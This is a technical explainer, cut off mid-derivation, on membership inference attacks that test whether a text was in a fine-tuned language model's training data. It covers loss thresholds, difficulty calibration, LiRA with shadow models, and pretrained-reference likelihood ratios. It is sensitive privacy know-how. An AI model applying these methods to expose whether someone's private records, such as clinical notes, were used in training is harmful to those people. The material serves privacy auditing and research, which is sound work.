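# Membership inference against fine-tuned language models by likelihood ratio with a reference model

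## Fine-tuned models and the question of membership

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The person attempting it, called the attacker, has the record and can query the model but cannot see the training data. When a company or a hospital has fine-tuned a language model on its own documents, the record is a text. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* that most established attacks on such models compare the text's probability under the fine-tuned model (the target model) with its probability under a second model that was not trained on it (the reference model). A much higher probability under the target model counts as evidence of membership.

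Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, trace the question of membership to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that an analyst could detect one person's presence in a mixture of many people's DNA. Shokri and colleagues extended the question to machine learning in 2017. The harm is clearest when everyone in the dataset shares a private trait. If a model was trained on the records of cancer patients, for example, showing that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Auditors also run membership inference attacks on their own models to measure how much the models leak about their training data.

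### How a language model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" or "clear" is likely and "refrigerator" is not. To score an existing text, the attacker runs the model over it and notes, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually stands there. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text:

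p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The product of several hundred token probabilities is tiny, so in practice people add their logarithms instead. This sum is the log-likelihood of the text, which is always zero or negative. Loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, so that long and short texts can be compared. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

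If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, the text has a probability of 1/256, a log-likelihood of −5.55, a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Loss and perplexity always rank texts in the same order, so attacks based on either are equivalent.

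Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a vast general corpus and continues training it on a much smaller set of texts. It adjusts all of the model's weights or, in the method known as LoRA, only small low-rank additions to them, to lower the loss on those texts. The model gets better at the texts in the set (the members) and also at other texts of the same kind, and an attacker sees only the two effects combined. The improvement that members and non-members share is the domain-adaptation gain, and it carries no information about membership.

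Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, for three passes over 10,000 synthetic educational texts. The loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 on the fine-tuning texts and 0.331 on held-out texts from the same source. So about 84% of the improvement on a fine-tuning text would have happened even if that text had been left out, and the attacker has to detect membership from the remaining 0.062.

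This attack requires the model's probabilities, not just its replies. Chen and colleagues assume access to the loss on each token. Anyone with the weights can compute it, and common serving software such as vLLM can return it for the user's own prompt.

### The membership game

Researchers define success at membership inference through a game between a challenger and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues gave an early version for machine learning in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), and Carlini, Chien and colleagues adapted it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). For texts, the game works as follows.

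1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution of texts and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a text at random from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh text from the same distribution (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the text, may query the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

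Yeom and colleagues show that when members and non-members come from the same distribution, the text alone is useless to the attacker. Heads and tails are equally probable until the attacker queries the model, so any success rate above one half must come from the model. If the non-members came from elsewhere, say from a later year, the attacker could win by guessing dates even if the model leaked nothing. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, compared four recent studies of language models and classed the test sets of three as wholly or partly assembled after the fact, which is how such mismatches arise.

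### Counting hits and false alarms

An attack normally gives each text a score, with higher scores for texts more likely to be members, and the attacker classifies texts above a chosen threshold as members. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that score above the threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that score above it. Suppose an attack gives five members the scores 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and five non-members the scores 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0.

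| Threshold | Members above it | Non-members above it | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 60% |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number, which is also the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. In the example, the member has the higher score in 18 of the 25 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

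Many papers report only the AUC or balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses when half the texts are members. Carlini and colleagues object that both are averages, which they consider unsuitable for measuring privacy. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everybody else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first is a serious breach for the people it exposes and the second is practically worthless. AUC doesn't reveal the breach either, because the first attack's AUC is also barely above one half. More than half of any AUC score comes from thresholds at which the attack wrongly flags over 50% of non-members, and no sensible attacker would use those thresholds.

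They therefore ask for the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1% or even 0.001%. This makes sense when members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate texts, of which 1,000 are members. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% flags 600 members and 19,800 non-members, so about 97% of the flagged texts are non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only 99 texts, so even a modest TPR would be informative.

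Researchers have followed the advice unevenly. All four studies that Baidoo and Diboo compared reported AUC, but only one reported TPR and FPR. Four papers are a small sample, but the complaint has not changed in five years.

### The loss attack

Training lowers the loss on members, so the simplest attack is to call a text a member if its loss is low enough.

Yeom and colleagues calculated how well an attack of this kind performs when the loss never exceeds some constant B. The attacker guesses "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. It therefore guesses "non-member" more often for fresh examples than for training examples, and the gap equals the difference between their average losses divided by B. This difference in average loss is the usual measure of overfitting, so an overfitted model always leaks membership to this attacker. A model that barely overfits can also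 leak membership. The same paper constructs a training algorithm that plants answers to secret queries in such a model, and these answers reveal membership almost perfectly.

Carlini and colleagues tested the threshold version on an image classifier. They trained it on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The classifier was 92% accurate on new pictures, 8 points below its accuracy on the training pictures. Yeom's theorem, applied to right-or-wrong errors, converts that 8-point gap into a balanced accuracy of 54%. The loss attack reached a balanced accuracy of 60%.

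Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack was most confident were members, only 48% were members. The attack did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. It beat chance only at identifying non-members, which attackers seldom want to do. Every picture in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member. On text, the attack did no better than chance overall, with a balanced accuracy of 50.0% against a small GPT-2 language model trained for 20 passes over half of a million-sentence Wikipedia corpus.

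Those results date from 2021, and the method has not worked much better on fine-tuned language models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on six synthetic datasets, the loss attack had an AUC between 0.553 and 0.592. At an FPR of 1%, it found between 1.4% and 2.3% of members, while random guessing would find 1%.

### Why a low loss is weak evidence

Loss alone is an unreliable sign of membership because texts differ greatly in how predictable they are before a model trains on them. A standard phrase has a low loss under any competent model. A doctor's note full of unusual names and drug doses has a high loss, and may still have a fairly high one after the model has partly memorised it. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) write in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* that a single threshold for all examples mixes up easy non-members with true members.

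*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) generated 200,000 samples from the largest GPT-2 model and searched those with the lowest perplexity for memorised training text. It found the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times on the web, and several hundred copies of one website's user guidelines. Many other samples were false positives, mostly a single phrase repeated many times, which GPT-2 predicts with high probability whether or not the passage was in its training data.

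Evidence of membership comes from the change that training on a record makes to a model's output. Oprea (2023), in lecture slides for *Seminar in Computer Security*, illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a person, Bob, has a disease. If the model outputs 0.55 when Bob's record is absent from training and 0.57 when it is present, an observer learns almost nothing about whether Bob's record was used. If the outputs are 0.36 and 0.70, the observer learns a lot. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on real data by training 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recording each picture's loss with and without that picture in the training set. Pictures varied both in how high the loss was when the picture was absent and in how low training could push it, so no single loss cut-off suits them all.

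### Subtracting the difficulty

The remedy is to ask whether the loss is low *for this text*. Watson and colleagues call it difficulty calibration. The attacker trains one or more reference models on other data from the same distribution as the target's training set, and subtracts their average score on an example from the target's:

calibrated score = score under the target − average score under the reference models

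With the log-likelihood as the score and a single reference model, the calibrated score is the text's log-likelihood under the target minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. This log-likelihood ratio is called the reference score for short. In an invented example, a stock legal sentence that was not in the fine-tuning set has a per-token loss of 0.6 under the reference model and 0.5 under the target, while a clinical note that was in the set has losses of 4.8 and 3.9. The loss attack wrongly ranks the legal sentence as the more likely member because its loss under the target is lower. The reference score is 0.1 per token for the legal sentence and 0.9 for the note, so it ranks the two texts correctly.

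*Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that images' log-losses before and after fine-tuning correlate at 0.989, so nearly all of the loss in this case reflects how difficult each image is. Subtracting the earlier loss left non-members clustered near zero, while members shifted towards lower fine-tuned loss.

Calibration improves the loss attack on some datasets but not others. Watson and colleagues, mostly using a single reference model, raised the attack's AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a small credit dataset. On CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes, the uncalibrated attack was already strong, and the AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.903. When Carlini and colleagues reran Watson's method against their small GPT-2, with 256 models trained for the comparison, balanced accuracy rose from 50.0% to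 65.4%, and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 0.1% to 1.1%.

Subtracting the reference model's score can also make the attack less accurate. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) points out that calibration raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high losses, which a plain threshold would have rejected correctly, until they overlap with the scores of members. A similar effect may explain the mixed results in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), where the attack on a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights used the original pretrained model as its reference. At an FPR of 1%, subtraction raised the TPR from 8.8% to 35.4% on the CNN-DM dataset but cut it from 26.6% to 7.8% on MedInstruct.

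Ideally, the attacker would subtract the loss that the target model would have given the text if the text had been left out of training. Nobody outside the training run can observe that loss, so a calibrated attack has to estimate it. Rita and colleagues, working with image classifiers, estimate it from the target model alone by querying it on similar images. The strongest attacks rely on other models, and LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues, trains many of them.

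## The likelihood-ratio test of Carlini et al. 2022

LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in 2022, treats membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses, that the text was in the target model's training set or that it wasn't. The reference score is a simplified form of this test, so the full test shows what the score leaves out.

### Two worlds

The starting weights, the choice of training examples and their order all vary randomly, so the same training recipe produces a slightly different model each time. For a given text x, the models the recipe could produce from training sets that contain x form a distribution, Q_in(x), and those it could produce from training sets without x form another, Q_out(x). The attacker has a single model f and must decide which distribution it came from.

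Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out in 1933 how best to choose between two fully specified hypotheses. Among all tests with a given FPR, the one with the highest TPR answers "member" when this ratio is above a threshold:

Λ(f; x) = p(f | Q_in(x)) / p(f | Q_out(x))

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood that training produces exactly this model when x is in the training set, divided by the likelihood that it does so when x is absent.

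If the attacker answers "member" whenever a certain outcome appears, that outcome adds its probability under Q_in to the TPR and its probability under Q_out to the FPR. An outcome with a probability of 10% under Q_in and 0.1% under Q_out adds 100 points of TPR for each point of FPR, while one with probabilities of 50% and 10% adds only 5. An attacker with a fixed limit on the FPR therefore gets the highest TPR by following the lemma, which means choosing the outcomes with the highest ratios first and stopping at the limit.

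The lemma assumes that both probabilities are known, but neither is known here. Even a small language model has millions of weights, and no formula gives the probability that training ends at one particular setting of them. Repeated training runs couldn't be used to estimate it either, because no two runs would end at the same weights.

### One number in place of a whole model

Carlini and colleagues replace the model with a single number, its loss on x. The attacker then compares two distributions of losses, one for models trained on x and one for models trained without it, and can estimate both from ordinary training runs. In an illustration from slides for a talk by Carlini and colleagues, five models trained on an example have losses on it from 1.1 to 4.3, and six models trained without it have losses from 7.5 to 12.1. If the target's loss on that example is 2, the example was almost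 certainly in its training set.

The replacement weakens the guarantee, because the lemma now covers only tests that use the loss, and a test that used more of the model might do better. Carlini and colleagues tried adding the size of the model's gradient on the example, which requires access to the weights. This raised the AUC but made no difference at low FPRs, so the loss seems to contain most of the information needed for confident detection, at least in image classifiers. The test also depends on how well the two distributions are estimated. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) points out that LiRA assumes both are Gaussian, and that the test may no longer be the best one if they are not.

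### The algorithm

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models in 2017. They trained many imitations of the target, then trained a further neural network on the imitations' outputs to tell members from non-members. In Carlini and colleagues' rerun on CIFAR-10, this found only 0.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA uses shadow models to learn about one example at a time:

1. The attacker draws datasets from the same distribution as the target's training data. Half of the shadow models train on datasets that include x, and the other half on datasets that don't.
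2. The attacker queries every shadow model on x, notes the probability p it gives to the correct answer, and converts it to φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the logit.
3. The attacker computes the mean and variance of the converted scores for the models with x (μ_in and σ²_in) and for the models without it (μ_out and σ²_out).
4. The attacker queries the target model on x and converts its probability in the same way, which gives φ_obs.
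5. The attack's score is the height of the first Gaussian curve at φ_obs divided by the height of the second:

Λ = N(φ_obs | μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs | μ_out, σ²_out)

The conversion to logits in step 2 makes the Gaussian assumption plausible. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and those for well-learned examples cluster just below 1. Their losses are also close together. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give losses of 0.010 and 0.001, but logits of 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues plotted all three quantities, and only the logits looked like a pair of bell curves. When p is very close to 1, rounding error makes 1 − p inaccurate, so they add up the probabilities of all the other answers instead. This requires the model's full output rather than the probability of one answer.

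The attack fits a Gaussian to the shadow models' scores because an attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% must know where the top thousandth of non-member scores begins, and 128 shadow models are too few to show this directly. Ye and colleagues, in work from the same period, counted how many shadow models had a lower loss than the target, but with N models this method cannot aim for an FPR below 1/N. A Gaussian lets the attacker extrapolate into the tail from a mean and a variance, and Carlini and colleagues report that it matched the counting method with 400 times fewer models. The extrapolation is wrong if the true distribution has a fatter tail than a Gaussian.

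Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of a large dataset, so that every example was in the training sets of half the models. An attacker with many candidates can therefore use the same models for all of them instead of training a new set for each.

Using more than 64 shadow models brought diminishing returns. Using fewer quickly weakened the attack, because a variance estimated from a few scores is unreliable. When each example kept its own mean but all examples shared one variance, 16 models came close to the best attack. With 1,024 models, there is enough data to estimate separate variances, and sharing one lowered the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 7.9%.

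### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker has trained shadow models with and without each of three texts and gives each text a single logit score based on its average token probability. The last column is the ratio from step 5.

| Text | Models without it: mean (s.d.) | Models with it: mean (s.d.) | Target model | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | −4.8 (0.3) | −4.0 (0.4) | −3.9 | 65 |
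| Stock legal sentence | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Chat message | −4.8 (0.9) | −4.0 (0.9) | −3.9 | 1.6 |

For the clinical note, the "with" curve has a height of 0.97 at −3.9 and the "without" curve has a height of 0.015, so the ratio is about 65. The legal sentence gets by far the highest score from the target model, but models trained without it give it almost as high a score, so the ratio is close to 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing.

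The chat message and the clinical note have the same means and the same target score. Subtracting the average score of the models trained without the text gives 0.9 for both, so difficulty calibration would rank them equally. But the chat message's score varies more between shadow models, so a gain of 0.9 is only one standard deviation, which often happens by chance, while for the note it is three. Sablayrolles and colleagues in 2019, and later Watson and colleagues, had estimated only the means. LiRA's main addition to their work is that it also uses the spread.

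A ratio of 65 multiplies the attacker's starting odds of membership by 65, so the final odds are 65 to 1 only if the starting odds were even. If one candidate in 100 is a member, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the ratio raises the probability of membership from 1% to about 40%.

### The offline variant

The full attack, which Carlini and colleagues call online, needs shadow models that have trained on x. The attacker therefore has to know x before training them, and each new batch of candidates calls for a new round of training. The offline variant trains only the models without x, and trains them in advance. With no "with" distribution there is no ratio to take, so the attacker runs a one-sided test, which asks how often a non-member would score this high:

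Λ_offline = 1 − Pr[Z > φ_obs], where Z follows N(μ_out, σ²_out)

In the invented example, the clinical note's score is three standard deviations above the mean of the models trained without it. A non-member would score at least that high 0.13% of the time, so the offline score is 0.9987. The legal sentence and the chat message are each one standard deviation above their means, which happens for 16% of non-members, so both have an offline score of 0.84.

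The offline attacker doesn't know how much training on a text would have moved its score. For some texts the score would hardly move, so the two curves nearly coincide and the online ratio is close to 1 whatever the target's score. The offline test would still return a high value for such a text if its score happened to be high. Even so, Carlini et al. found that at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline TPR was at most 20% lower (in relative terms) than the online TPR with the same number of shadow models.

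If the attacker also drops the variance and keeps only one model without x, the offline attack reduces to the reference score.

### What the attack found

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and one text dataset. They used 256 shadow models for each dataset except ImageNet, where they used 64. The text experiment used the small GPT-2 on which the loss attack had failed. Its members were half of the million sentences in WikiText-103, the Wikipedia corpus. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

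| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loss minus the shadow models' mean loss (Watson and colleagues) | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| LiRA, offline | 7.1% | 22.3% | 1.2% |
| LiRA, online | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On WikiText-103, LiRA finds 14 times as many members as the loss attack. Its TPR is 1.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, so from half a million member sentences and half a million non-member sentences, it flags about 7,000 members and 500 non-members. About 93% of the flagged sentences are therefore members, but this figure depends on half of the candidates being members. LiRA misses the other 98.6% of members at this threshold.

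Most of the gain on text came from the subtraction, which reached 1.1% by itself. Converting the scores to logits added nothing, and fitting a Gaussian brought the offline attack to 1.2%. The online attack, which also uses models trained on the sentence, reached 1.4%. The same additions mattered far more on CIFAR-10. Querying the target on flipped and shifted copies of each picture, which has no counterpart in the text experiment, also mattered there. One likely reason for the difference is that the logit of a small probability is close to its log-probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a log-probability of −3.91 and a logit of −3.89. At the stricter FPR of 0.001%, LiRA's relative lead on text is larger (0.09% against 0.02% for Watson's method), but both find very few sentences.

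*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports a separate test on CIFAR-10, also with 256 shadow models, in which LiRA did best of four attacks. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.61 but was close to chance at low FPRs, as in the original experiments.

The attacker in these experiments arguably knew too much, because the shadow models trained on data that overlapped with the target's and used the target's own recipe. Carlini and colleagues relaxed both assumptions, again on images. Shadow models trained on separate data from the same distribution worked just as well. Data from a different distribution lowered the TPR but raised the AUC, which they could not explain. Guessing the wrong optimizer made almost no difference, and using a similar architecture weakened the attack only slightly, but guessing the wrong data augmentation weakened it more. They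 also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that someone else had trained and published. Using the wrong architecture for the shadow models cut the TPR against one of these from 5% to 4%.

Models that overfit more, with a larger gap between training and test accuracy, were generally easier to attack, but some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in TPR. More accurate models were also easier to attack. Unusual examples were the most exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the separation between the "with" and "without" curves as the distance between their means divided by the sum of their standard deviations. The separation was close to zero for ordinary pictures, somewhat higher for pictures from a related dataset, and much higher for pictures with deliberately wrong labels. If text behaves the same way, a strange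 note in a fine-tuning set is at more risk than a routine one.

### One score for a whole sentence

LiRA is easiest to define for a classifier, which gives one probability to the correct label. A language model gives a probability to every token in a sentence, and Carlini and colleagues do not state how they combined these into a single score for GPT-2. They also do not state whether the model started from random weights or from the pretrained GPT-2. They write that they "train a small GPT-2" model, in the same terms they use for the image classifiers, which suggests training from scratch but doesn't settle it. The 1.4% is therefore a poor guide to fine-tuned models. The model was also trained for 20 epochs (full passes over the data), which would be long for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used three.

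Rossi and colleagues tested LiRA by fine-tuning 64 copies of the one-billion-weight Pythia model on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves. They added 10,000 sequences from the test set, putting each one in the training data of half the copies. Each copy then served as the target in turn, with the other 63 as shadow models. The most direct version of LiRA averages the token scores of each sequence and fits the two Gaussians to these averages. At an FPR of 0.01%, this version found barely more members than chance.

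Rossi and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging the token losses. An average hides which tokens improved, and it is a sufficient summary only if the losses on different tokens are independent, which they aren't in language. Their alternative treats the 128 token losses of a sequence as a 128-dimensional vector and fits multivariate Gaussians, so the test also uses the correlations between token losses. Such a Gaussian has 8,256 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from 64 models, so they shrank the estimates towards a simpler pattern with no correlations and used the same covariances for members and non-members. In two settings, the fine-tuned Pythia and a small recurrent network trained from scratch, the new version found up to 87.5 times as many members as plain LiRA at the same FPR.

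Plain LiRA on Pythia also stopped improving at 32 shadow models, while the multivariate versions kept improving as the number grew towards 484. So a weak result for plain LiRA on text may reflect the averaging more than a lack of memorisation. LiRA is also hard to scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models from scratch for LiRA and still got AUCs below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

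### The 2026 re-evaluation

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that the usual tests overstate LiRA's effectiveness. The target models are overconfident about their training data. Researchers set the attack's threshold using the target's own members and non-members, which no outside attacker has. Researchers also assume that half of the candidates are members, and they rarely check whether a second training run would expose the same examples.

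Jebreel and colleagues changed all four conditions. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models, as in the original work, and used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of traffic-sign images and a set of shopping records, but no text. For each image dataset, they trained a baseline with the original recipe and fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, they also trained a version from scratch with standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the images, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a stronger penalty on large weights. They measured overconfidence by the loss ratio, the test loss divided by the training loss.

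The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for online LiRA. The TPR column uses the favourable threshold, set on the target model. The precision columns give the share of flagged images that are members when the attacker sets the threshold on shadow models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
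|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitted | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The baseline model was 93.6% accurate on new pictures, but its loss on training pictures was almost zero, giving a loss ratio of 71. LiRA exploits this gap between the loss on training pictures and on new ones. Removing most of the gap cut the TPR by a factor of nearly four without hurting accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the same measures cut the TPR from 15.8% to 3.1% and lowered accuracy by about one point. Across 41 configurations, models with a loss ratio below 2 were much harder to attack than the rest.

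The fine-tuned version is the most similar to a fine-tuned language model, and it leaked the least. But it also had a different architecture and trained for only 5 epochs, while the others trained for up to 100, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

LiRA's measured precision depends on how the threshold for its scores is set. With 25,000 non-members per model, an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives, so a threshold set on the target itself sits just above the highest-scoring non-member, and precision is 100% by construction. When Jebreel and colleagues instead used the median threshold from the shadow models, the actual FPR for the less overfitted CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. It also varied widely between targets. The 66.5% precision in the table has a standard deviation of 35 points, so the attack was almost always right about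 some models and mostly wrong about others, and an outside attacker couldn't tell which kind they were attacking.

The choice of variant caused part of this damage. With one variance for all pictures, the actual FPR on the same models fell to 0.002%, precision when 1% of candidates were members rose to 80%, and the attack found more members. The advice to use a separate variance for each example whenever there are enough shadow models doesn't seem to hold for models that generalise well.

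Finally, Jebreel and colleagues tested whether the attack exposes the same pictures each time by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. At an FPR of 0.001%, the runs flagged 4,833 different pictures in total, but only 367 appeared in all 12 runs. Any two runs agreed on about half of their combined picks. A list of "vulnerable records" from a single audit therefore depends mostly on that audit's random seeds, and an owner who removed only those records would miss many others.

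The ranking of examples by LiRA score was much more stable across runs. Ranks had an average correlation of 0.83 over the whole dataset, and when a picture dropped out of the top 1% in one run, it was still in the top 6% about nine times out of ten. Jebreel and colleagues therefore recommend LiRA for ranking records by risk but advise against using one run to pick out a small set of exposed ones. They also note that variation between runs doesn't show how safe a particular deployed model is, since an example can leak from that model even if it wouldn't leak from a retrained copy. A model's owner knows which records are members, so the favourable threshold is fair for an internal audit.

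They did not test generative models, so it is unknown how far the drop carries over to text. Their results do confirm that LiRA needs a lot of compute. Training 256 small image classifiers took them about 29 hours, compared with 7 minutes for the target alone. Someone attacking a language model would need the same multiple of a much larger amount of compute.

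## Replacing the trained models with one pretrained reference

When the target is a fine-tuned model, the attacker can avoid training LiRA's shadow models. The owner usually started from a published pretrained model, which the attacker can also download. That model was not trained on the fine-tuning set, so it can replace all the shadow models trained without the text being tested. The attacker computes the text's log-likelihood under the target and subtracts its log-likelihood under the pretrained model.

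### The score and the procedure

In symbols, the reference score of a text x is

S(x) = log p_T(x) − log p_R(x)

Each log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so the score is too. At every position, the attacker subtracts the reference's log-probability for the actual token from the target's. The procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker runs the target over the text once. This single forward pass gives the probability of every token in its place.
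2. The attacker runs the pretrained reference over the same text.
3. The attacker subtracts the two log-likelihoods and usually divides the result by the number of tokens.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker calls the text a member.

To choose the threshold, the attacker scores texts of the same kind that the owner cannot have used for fine-tuning, and picks a value that only an acceptable share of them exceed. A threshold of zero would be a poor choice because the domain-adaptation gain raises the average non-member's score above zero.

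### A worked example

Suppose a letting agency has fine-tuned a model on its tenants' letters, and an attacker has two texts. The stock line "Please let us know if you have any questions." was not in the training set, but a complaint about a boiler leaking onto a harpsichord was. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Text | Tokens | Log-likelihood, target | Log-likelihood, reference | Loss under target | Score, total | Score per token |
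|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock line (non-member) | 10 | −7 | −9 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Boiler complaint (member) | 20 | −104 | −120 | 5.2 | 16 | 0.8 |

The loss attack ranks the stock line first because it is easy to predict, even though it is a non-member, while the reference score ranks the complaint first. If 99% of the attacker's comparison letters score below 0.5 per token, a threshold of 0.5 flags the complaint but not the stock line.

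### Adding, averaging and dividing

The total and the average agree in this example, but they can disagree when texts differ in length. A standard notice of 200 tokens that was not in the fine-tuning set and gained 0.2 per token, like the stock line, would have a total score of 40, well above the complaint's 16. The domain-adaptation gain accumulates with length, so ranking by the total favours long texts whether or not they are members.

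Averaging removes this bias but dilutes memorisation that is confined to a few tokens. If a letter of 500 tokens contains a memorised payment reference of 10 tokens, each with a gain of 3, those tokens add only 0.06 to the letter's average. Averages over very short texts are also noisy, because one unusual token can change them a lot.

Some studies divide instead of subtracting. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) divides the target's perplexity by the reference's. This gives the same ranking as the per-token score, in reverse order, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Dividing the *losses* gives a different ranking. In the example, the stock line's loss falls to 78% of its original value and the complaint's only to 87%, so the loss ratio would pick the stock line.

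On real models, dividing the losses often works better than that example suggests. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on Pythia-2.8B. The table gives the AUC on three of their synthetic datasets, with the TPR at 1% FPR in parentheses.

| Dataset | Loss attack | Subtracting the losses | Dividing the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.568 (1.7%) | 0.692 (4.5%) | 0.703 (3.7%) |
| Stanford | 0.590 (2.3%) | 0.742 (8.0%) | 0.781 (8.0%) |
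| Stories | 0.587 (2.0%) | 0.719 (7.9%) | 0.769 (9.1%) |

Division has a higher AUC than subtraction on all three datasets, though not always a higher TPR. One possible reason is that fine-tuning lowers the loss more on hard texts than on easy ones, even for non-members. Dividing would then cancel some of the domain-adaptation gain that subtraction leaves in. Both versions find far more members than the loss attack does.

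### Two ratios with one name

Subtracting log-likelihoods gives the logarithm of the ratio p_T(x) / p_R(x), which many papers call the likelihood ratio. LiRA's Λ has the same name but is a different quantity, and the literature often confuses the two. For example, Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on about 3,000 descriptions of adverse drug events, compared each text's probability under the fine-tuned and original models, and credited the attack to the LiRA paper.

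LiRA treats the model as random for a fixed text. Both probabilities in the ratio are over models, so the attacker needs many models to estimate them.

The reference score treats both models as fixed and the text as random. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypotheses: the text came from the general population of such texts, or it came from the target's training set. The reference model approximates the distribution of the population, and the target model approximates that of the training set. If both approximations were exact, the ratio of their likelihoods would be the best possible test for telling the two sources apart, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

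A pretrained reference is far from that ideal. It models general web text, while the target models letting-agency letters, including ones it was not trained on. The target therefore gives a new letter from the same agency a higher likelihood than the reference does, so the ratio rises for members and non-members alike.

The ratio is not the odds of membership. The complaint's total score of 16 means that the target gives it about 9 million times the probability that the reference does. The 200-token notice has a much larger ratio, about 2 × 10¹⁷, yet it was not in the set. Unlike LiRA's ratio, a reference score gives no information about the odds until the attacker compares it with the scores of known non-members.

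### When the two rank texts alike

Even so, under certain assumptions the reference score and LiRA put texts in the same order. Let φ be the text's log-likelihood under the target, and suppose LiRA works directly with φ. Models trained without the text have scores with mean μ_out, and training on the text raises that mean by d. If both curves are Gaussian with the same variance σ², the squared terms in φ cancel and the logarithm of LiRA's ratio becomes

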